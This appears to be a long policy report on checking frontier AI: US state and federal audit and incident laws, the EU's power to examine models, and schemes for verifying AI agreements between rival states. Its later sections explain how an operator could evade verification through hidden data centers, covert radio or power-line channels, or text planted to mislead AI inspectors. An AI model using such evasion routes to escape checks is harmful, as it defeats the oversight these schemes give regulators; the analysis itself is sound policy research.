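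Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but Illinois shortens this to 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Under the California and Illinois definitions, theft of a model's weights is itself a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company whose most valuable model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service might therefore have no duty under these laws to tell the state until someone was hurt.

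California's legislators had already tried to require audits in 2024, with SB 1047. The bill would have made developers assess their models' risks and put safeguards in place, subject to third-party auditing, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were.

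A July 2025 version of SB 53 was milder but still required annual audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed the audits before the final vote, probably to address opponents' concerns, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) gave in September as the reason for changes to the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted audits in New York too, but that neither final law required them. The reasons are less clear in New York, but Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the act to match California's more closely, and an audit requirement would have made that harder.

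Without an auditor, a reader in California or New York can only compare a company's framework with the company's own account of how it followed that framework. Both states prohibit materially false statements, so these documents are more credible than ordinary publicity. But before enforcing that ban, an attorney general would need a reason to suspect that a statement was false, which would most likely come from an employee.

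### Protection for employees who report problems

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager, and can sue over retaliation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

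Illinois copied most of this, but SB 315 itself creates no private right to sue, and it leaves employees' rights under the state's general whistleblower law intact. New York's act has no comparable section.

Illinois protects employees who report to the attorney general, the state agency, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company but, oddly, not those who report to the outside auditor. An engineer who told the auditor about an unmonitored model would have to find legal protection elsewhere. Yet an auditor working from the company's documents is likely to miss that kind of gap in monitoring. Adding the auditor to the list would impose almost no burden.

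The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026, offers broader protection. It covers contractors as well as employees, and under some conditions it protects people who go to the press. It will be less help to the many staff of frontier developers who work in the United States.

### Europe's power to examine a model

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

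Article 92 lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a model for itself. It can do this if the documents it has requested aren't enough to show whether a provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Before demanding access, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

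The demand must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. The Commission can ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to support a request for white-box access, but it doesn't mention weights, and a company would probably dispute this. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the work, and they must be independent of every AI provider. Because the company doesn't choose them, this removes the main conflict of interest in the Illinois audit.

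General-purpose models have been subject to the Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 yet, because it doesn't have to announce requests for access.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing. A company can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched properly and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

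Under the chapter, signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. SB 315 has no equivalent protection for auditors.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Meta is therefore subject to Article 92 even though it never promised under the code to bring in outside evaluators.

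### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

On September 29, 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass immediately if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

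The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to adopt safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat. The 45-day requirement would have replaced the voluntary arrangement in Trump's executive order, which invites companies to provide up to 30 days of access.

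Warner said the bill was "as pared down as possible". Cruz said it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the growing number of state laws, and objected to legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

Cruz had a reasonable point about procedure, since unanimous consent would have skipped a debate on a major new power. His concern about the Commerce Department is also hard to dismiss, because CAISI stopped publishing its safety reports while it was part of that department. But judges usually act after somebody has brought a case. They could stop the board from misusing its powers but couldn't test a model before its release.

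Cruz was working on a rival bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators were considering a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was meeting this duty. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. But the talks had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

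Warner's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would make developers give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the NSA could then offer guidance, but couldn't hold back the release or make the company fix anything. The bill defines frontier models by what they can do, so efficient models wouldn't be exempt for falling below a computing threshold. But it would also give one agency copies of every frontier company's weights. A login or a secure enclave would give the NSA much of the same information without creating such an attractive target for thieves.

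The House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), is closer to the Illinois law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and it would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A commentary on the bill, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, notes that three of its four triggers for reporting an incident require no actual harm. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies they audit. None of the state laws requires a similar annual review.

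Warner promised to keep pushing the blocked bill, but expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

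### What happens when a developer refuses access

The laws and bills differ most sharply in what a company would risk by keeping an outsider out.

| Law or bill | Who can ask for access | What a refusal could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the company has hired | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| California SB 53 | The act gives nobody a right to examine a model | Nothing for refusing; up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report |
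| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Nothing for refusing; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the act's other rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Warner's July bill | The NSA | At least $100,000 a day while the model is available |

An auditor in Illinois can't force a company to give it access. It can describe in its report what the company withheld, or resign, and the attorney general would then have to sue to enforce the law. The company would probably argue that the missing material wasn't "reasonably necessary". If it lost, its first fine could be no more than 0.2% of revenue, even for the smallest company the act covers. A moderately deep audit, at AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, would cost about as much as the maximum fine.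 Publicity may deter companies from withholding material more than the fine does.

A European fine could be large enough to change a company's decision, since the maximum for a company with $100 billion in annual revenue would be $3 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it would need serious evidence to do so over a systemic risk, and a company that refuses access could prevent it from getting that evidence. The company can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts, and the delay might leave the model obsolete before anyone examined it.

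Warner's daily fines would put more pressure on a company that hoped to delay. They would exceed the Illinois maximum for a first violation after ten days. In 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much higher rate of at least $1 million a day for developers that did not comply with mandatory federal testing, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

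### The arguments over compulsion

In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Britain's experience supports their argument, because its institute had no law to invoke when the White House asked Anthropic to hold back new models. A legal right wouldn't have removed the American pressure, but Anthropic would have had to weigh that pressure against a duty to Britain. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, also doubted that companies approaching enormous stock market listings would put safety ahead of the share price.

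The audit fee is a weak objection to the Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, which is about 0.12% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. Staff time and the exposure of secrets may cost the company more than the fee, and compulsory access before release could cost even more by delaying a product.

Companies also complain of conflicting state rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the three laws as an emerging patchwork. So far, though, the laws overlap more than they conflict. A company that reported incidents within 72 hours and hired an auditor would meet most of the three states' requirements. Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal law instead, if it judged that law's audit and reporting requirements at least equivalent to its own.

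The dispute over federal law is therefore mainly about whether to keep the state requirements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. If Congress overrode SB 315 without requiring audits itself, it would abolish the only mandatory annual audit before anyone had carried one out. It would be fairer to override state audit rules only once an equivalent federal rule took effect.

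Real conflicts are more likely between the laws of different countries. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models. If it did so again while the European Commission was demanding access under Article 92, the company could not obey both. It would help if the US and the EU agreed beforehand to exempt regulators' tests from such controls.

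Liability is a more serious problem. The Illinois attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and the audit report lists the breaches. Companies would be paying for evidence against themselves, and people harmed by a model might also cite the report in lawsuits under other laws. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks and hire lenient auditors. Illinois could reduce that incentive by promising smaller fines for problems that a company disclosed fully and fixed quickly, while keeping the full penalty for concealment.

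Auditors could also be sued, and the act doesn't protect those who are careful or penalize those who aren't. It requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are established for company accounts but barely exist so far for frontier AI. If the state doesn't adopt a standard before 2028, the first auditors will have to guess what a court would consider adequate.

The shortage of auditors is the best argument for moving slowly. MultiState says the later start of the Illinois audits gives about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. But the accord's signatories have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, so they will be competing for the same few people much sooner. The European code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is sensible while the field is small, as long as the Commission checks how hard they looked. Illinois has no such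 exception, so a company that can't find a good auditor in 2028 may hire a poor one.

A compulsory audit could also displace a better voluntary one. METR already sees more at Anthropic than SB 315 clearly requires, and a company that had to pay for a narrow compliance audit might decide it had done enough. But the act doesn't prevent companies from offering more, and it would matter most at a company that wouldn't have invited METR on its own.

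## Verification between rival states

The auditors and regulators described so far can usually rely on a contract or a court, but a rival government cannot. If the United States and China agreed to limit what their AI systems could do, neither would take the word of the other's auditors, and neither would let the other's officials move freely around an AI company's offices, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. AAL-4, the highest assurance level, is meant for this degree of distrust, but nobody can yet provide it. Unlike private evaluators, governments can spy instead.

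### What spies can learn

The best-known case for relying partly on espionage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would put the other powers at the rival's mercy or, if the rival lost control of it, endanger everyone. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

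The proposed ladder of escalation starts with espionage, because a state must know what to sabotage before it can act. The higher rungs are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centers. The ladder's proponents think spying would be easy because, at most AI companies, a state would need only an undiscovered flaw in iPhones or in Slack, the workplace messaging service. The state could also learn what individual scientists were working on and read things that a stolen model wouldn't contain, such as arguments over whether to stop a training run.

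Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to depend on espionage. Inspections would help states distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that AI inspectors could read a company's code on site and report only whether it complied.

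Several critics doubt that spies would see enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this problem is bigger than the strategy allows for. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether a great power would recognize the critical threshold before a rival reached it.

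IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that American companies probably won't have good enough security to stop China from following their technical progress. Even so, a spy might read everything a company's researchers wrote and still misjudge how close they were to a breakthrough, because the researchers might not know either. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence against its critics but still tie it to a set of stabilizing measures.

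In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the more practical objection that what intelligence agencies learn about AI programs shouldn't be expected to be "reliable, mutual, or politically useful". A company can suddenly cut off a source by improving its security. One country may learn far more than the other, leaving the other with little reason to trust the deal. A government that catches a violation may keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could expose the spy or the hacked phone that supplied it.

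Until 1987, the superpowers verified every agreement on nuclear weapons by spying from a distance, without inspecting each other's sites. They could do this because they were counting large objects such as missile silos, which satellites can photograph. A satellite can show roughly how big a data center is, but not whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

### The agreements in the Oxford study

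Harack and colleagues ask which agreements states could verify if they cooperated. They sort possible agreements into five families and assess how well one or two examples from each could be verified in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years' work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
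| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an AI emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits on transfers arise because the sender has to accept some risk that the recipient will misuse what it gets.

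The study deliberately assumes difficult conditions. It assumes that developers can train a large model across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't ignore the small ones. It also assumes that better algorithms may soon get much more out of the same chips, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work in detail. A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

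Many agreements seem verifiable without speculative technology, though some would need heavy investment in new equipment. Others face both technical and political barriers, which are greatest for detailed rules on mobile devices such as autonomous weapons. An inspector might examine a drone and find that its software complies, but its owner could install different software the next day. Research and policy in the next few years could make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

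Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could make a small number of important data centers verifiable in about a year, and that a sturdier system covering more computing would take one to three years of intense effort. These estimates depend on a neutral data center that both sides would build, guard and use to check each other's secret data. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build one.

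In April, Harack (2026) restated the case more hopefully in *AI Verification*, arguing that governments and companies could begin with confidential computing, the technology behind the secure enclaves described earlier, which many leading AI chips already support. He thought the method that OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AISI had tested could be "applied at scale today". That seems premature, since the trial ran GPT-2 and the later one with Gemini used a single chip. Harack sensibly added that existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to trust it with a state's secrets if China or the United States tried hard to break in.

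### A design for two sides that trust no common chip

An enclave requires both sides to trust the company that made the chip, so neither an American nor a Chinese chip would be well suited to verification between Washington and Beijing. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could hide a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits. Cankaya notes in the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

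In Cankaya's design, the side that runs the data center (the "operator") and the rival government (the "verifier") therefore each use their own computers and check the other's. The only parts both must trust are simple enough to inspect, such as optical splitters, which use fused glass fibers to copy a beam of light.

1. The operator puts its AI servers inside a guarded perimeter, so that their traffic with the outside world travels only along known fiber-optic links.
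2. A splitter copies the traffic to a small device supplied by the verifier. The device sends out only a hash, or fingerprint, of each batch of traffic, which doesn't reveal the contents.
3. The operator watches this outgoing signal through another splitter and recomputes the hashes, to make sure the device isn't smuggling out secrets. It also retransmits the signal through its own equipment, which strips out anything hidden in the timing or the light.
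4. The operator keeps the original data and a list of what the hashes represent, such as a particular model's answer to a customer.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator brings the matching data, the model and its settings into a sealed room inside the data center.
6. In the room, separate computers belonging to the operator, the verifier and preferably a third party check the data against the hashes. They rerun the computation and judge whether the rules allowed it.
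7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a very short result goes out to both sides. If they disagree, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The operator has to commit to a hash of its records before it knows which computations the verifier will pick. If it later swaps a forbidden request for a harmless one, the hash won't match. If it supplies the real request but lies about which model answered, rerunning the request on the claimed model should produce a different answer.

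The rerun has to be exact, because a cheat could hide information in any unexplained differences. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so the operator must also record the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but a frontier model spread across hundreds of chips would be a harder test.

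### How many checks are enough

The calculation for monitored sessions also applies here. If a share *f* of the recorded computations breaks the rules, *n* independent random checks all miss the violations with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so they catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Random checks | 1% of computations break the rules | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
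| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, if *n* checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 3/*n* of all computations. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the data center, so five thousand checks are as informative about 17 billion computations as about 17 million. That makes the scheme practical.

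The verifier's chance of catching a cheat also grows with time. A state that breaks the rules in 0.1% of its computations has a 37% chance of escaping detection over a day of 1,000 checks, but only about a 0.1% chance over a week at that rate. Cankaya assumes that a state which has signed an agreement wants to avoid being caught even once. Such a state should give up cheating when the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain.

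Even a small share of violations can be a large number. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so if 0.1% of them broke the rules, there would be 17 million violations a day. Random checks are good at exposing sustained cheating like this, but they are very unlikely to catch a single violation. If the operator used the fleet just once to help design a biological weapon, 5,000 checks would have about a one in 3.4 million chance of picking that request.

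The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict or influence the verifier's choices, and that every check of a bad computation detects the violation. The second assumption is realistic for a rule such as "run only approved models", since a rerun either matches an approved model or doesn't. It is less realistic for a ban on certain uses, where software must determine what a conversation was for. If the software detected only half of the violations, 1,000 checks at *f* = 0.1% would have a 39% chance of catching at least one, instead of 63%. Cankaya would use AI inspectors for these decisions, but someone could mislead them by planting text in the data.

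As with the monitored sessions, the most important assumption is that the record is complete. An operator could pass any number of checks in one building while training a forbidden model in another that the record omits.

### Computing that never enters the record

An operator could hide work inside the monitored building by sending the results out another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya would use sensors, filters and jamming to limit any such channel to less than a few kilobits a second, and thinks blocking it completely would be much harder. A channel that slow would be useless for stealing a large model, but one kilobit a second could still carry about 1.8 million words of plain text a day, which might be enough for someone who wanted only the answers to a few secret questions. The verifier could also fill the machines' memory with random data and check that it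 was all there, leaving no room for a hidden program, though this would interrupt the operator's work.

Hidden data centers are a bigger problem than declared ones. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat searching for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking declared computing. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The last three could help find a secret site, because people still have to build and run it. How well these three would work depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are.

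Counting chips would also narrow the search. The Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. If a country was known to own two million suitable chips and inspectors had accounted for 1.9 million, it could be hiding at most 100,000, unless it had made or smuggled in some that nobody had counted.

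According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which analysts might notice by studying the power grid. However, some naval reactors could supply that much power without using the grid. Chips have also been getting more efficient, with computing power per watt growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing would need only about 32 megawatts three years later. Analysts may also struggle to tell an underground data center from any other underground building.

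*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train a large model on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research itself, some aimed at secret projects. Research limits would be especially hard to enforce by counting chips, because a few people can carry a better algorithm in their heads.

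Espionage therefore has a role even in a cooperative system. Harack and colleagues reject it as the main method but would use it to check whether the other side's declarations were complete. Spies are better suited to this than to tracking millions of daily computations, because a single photograph or talkative engineer could reveal an undeclared building. Inspections in turn make espionage easier, because if inspectors can account for most of a country's chips, its rival's intelligence agency has fewer places to search.

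### What arms inspectors were allowed to see

Arms-control negotiators have long had to let inspectors in without giving away military secrets. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American inspectors waited outside a Soviet missile factory and X-rayed containers big enough to hold a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors watched the exits of a plant in Utah. Inspection rules for nuclear weapons have allowed the host to shroud sensitive objects, or had inspectors measure and weigh an item from the outside.

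The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets one member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The host can remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. An audit agreement for AI could usefully borrow this last rule, because a company that withholds something from an auditor often has no duty to offer a substitute. But no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules work when a host has something to hide.

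Nuclear researchers also built something similar to Cankaya's sealed room. Their "information barriers" measure a warhead's radiation but show the inspector only a yes or a no, because the exact readings would reveal the warhead's design. One of these systems, CIVET, used simple hardware that both sides could examine and software that they had developed together. An AI company's daily traffic is much more complex than a warhead reading, though, and the computers in Cankaya's room would need to be far more complicated.

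AI inspections should be easier in one respect, because a person walking through a data center sees the layout, machines and cables but learns almost nothing about the software. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from advanced weapons, so that future inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. The main difficulty is the number of chips, because inspectors could never repeatedly examine millions of them by hand. They could instead check the equipment when it was installed and revisit small random samples.

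Other precedents are less encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, partly because effective inspections might expose the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime. States sometimes refuse access for reasons other than cheating, but a rival will find those reasons hard to believe.

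### False alarms and unbuilt hardware

A check can fail because the operator cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Suppose honest computations failed one check in 10,000. A verifier that ran 5,000 checks a day would then get a false alarm every two days on average. If it treated every failure as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it excused them all, an operator could cheat without being caught.

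In reply, Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know which errors are normal, and agreeing beforehand on how an investigation would proceed. That is reasonable, but the paper leaves the investigation itself to others, and the investigation may be the hardest part to negotiate. The operator would want to limit how much an alarm could force it to reveal. Each fault can also leak a little information, and a dishonest verifier could cause faults on purpose, so Cankaya would cap the number of faults.

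Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Commercial network taps are common, and stock exchanges use them to record traffic, but the whole system hasn't been tested against a determined state. Nobody has yet built one necessary component, a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic using fixed circuits instead of programmable software. The design also works better for models answering requests than for models in training. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the guarded perimeter might have to enclose the whole cluster.

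Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. But they argue that whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology and could start sooner, and that a cheating state would have to defeat several layers at once. That second argument holds only if the layers are independent, and a government that frightened its engineers into silence could weaken the whistleblower programs and the interviews together.

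Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. They are slow to produce, but random sampling would reduce the number needed. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. But frontier models are much larger, and such proofs can't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

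### Whether governments want verification

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could be valuable in a crisis and might one day help settle a false alarm, but neither announcement gives one country the right to check anything in the other. Within a week, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported less enthusiasm for cooperation in Washington.

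The two presidents went a little further in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported their shared view that AI shouldn't launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side had explained how this would work. Such a promise is close to the kind the Oxford study found hardest to verify. To check it, a rival would have to inspect weapons and command systems, which are among the last things either country would open to the other.

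Skeptics can fairly say that better technology won't create the will to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armies want the dangerous abilities a treaty would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Harack and colleagues agree that nothing will happen without political will, but they point out that a government may refuse a deal it would otherwise like because it can't check compliance. Negotiators for the Chemical Weapons Convention spent decades on verification before states would sign.

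Baker and colleagues add that political will can appear suddenly, as it did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Verification equipment takes longer to develop. Engineers worked on nuclear verification for many years before the INF Treaty used the results, and even the crash program in the Oxford study would take about a year to cover a few data centers. If an AI disaster persuaded Washington and Beijing to sign an agreement before anyone had built the taps and the sealed rooms, the two governments would have to depend on spies, interviews and whistleblowers for at least the first year.
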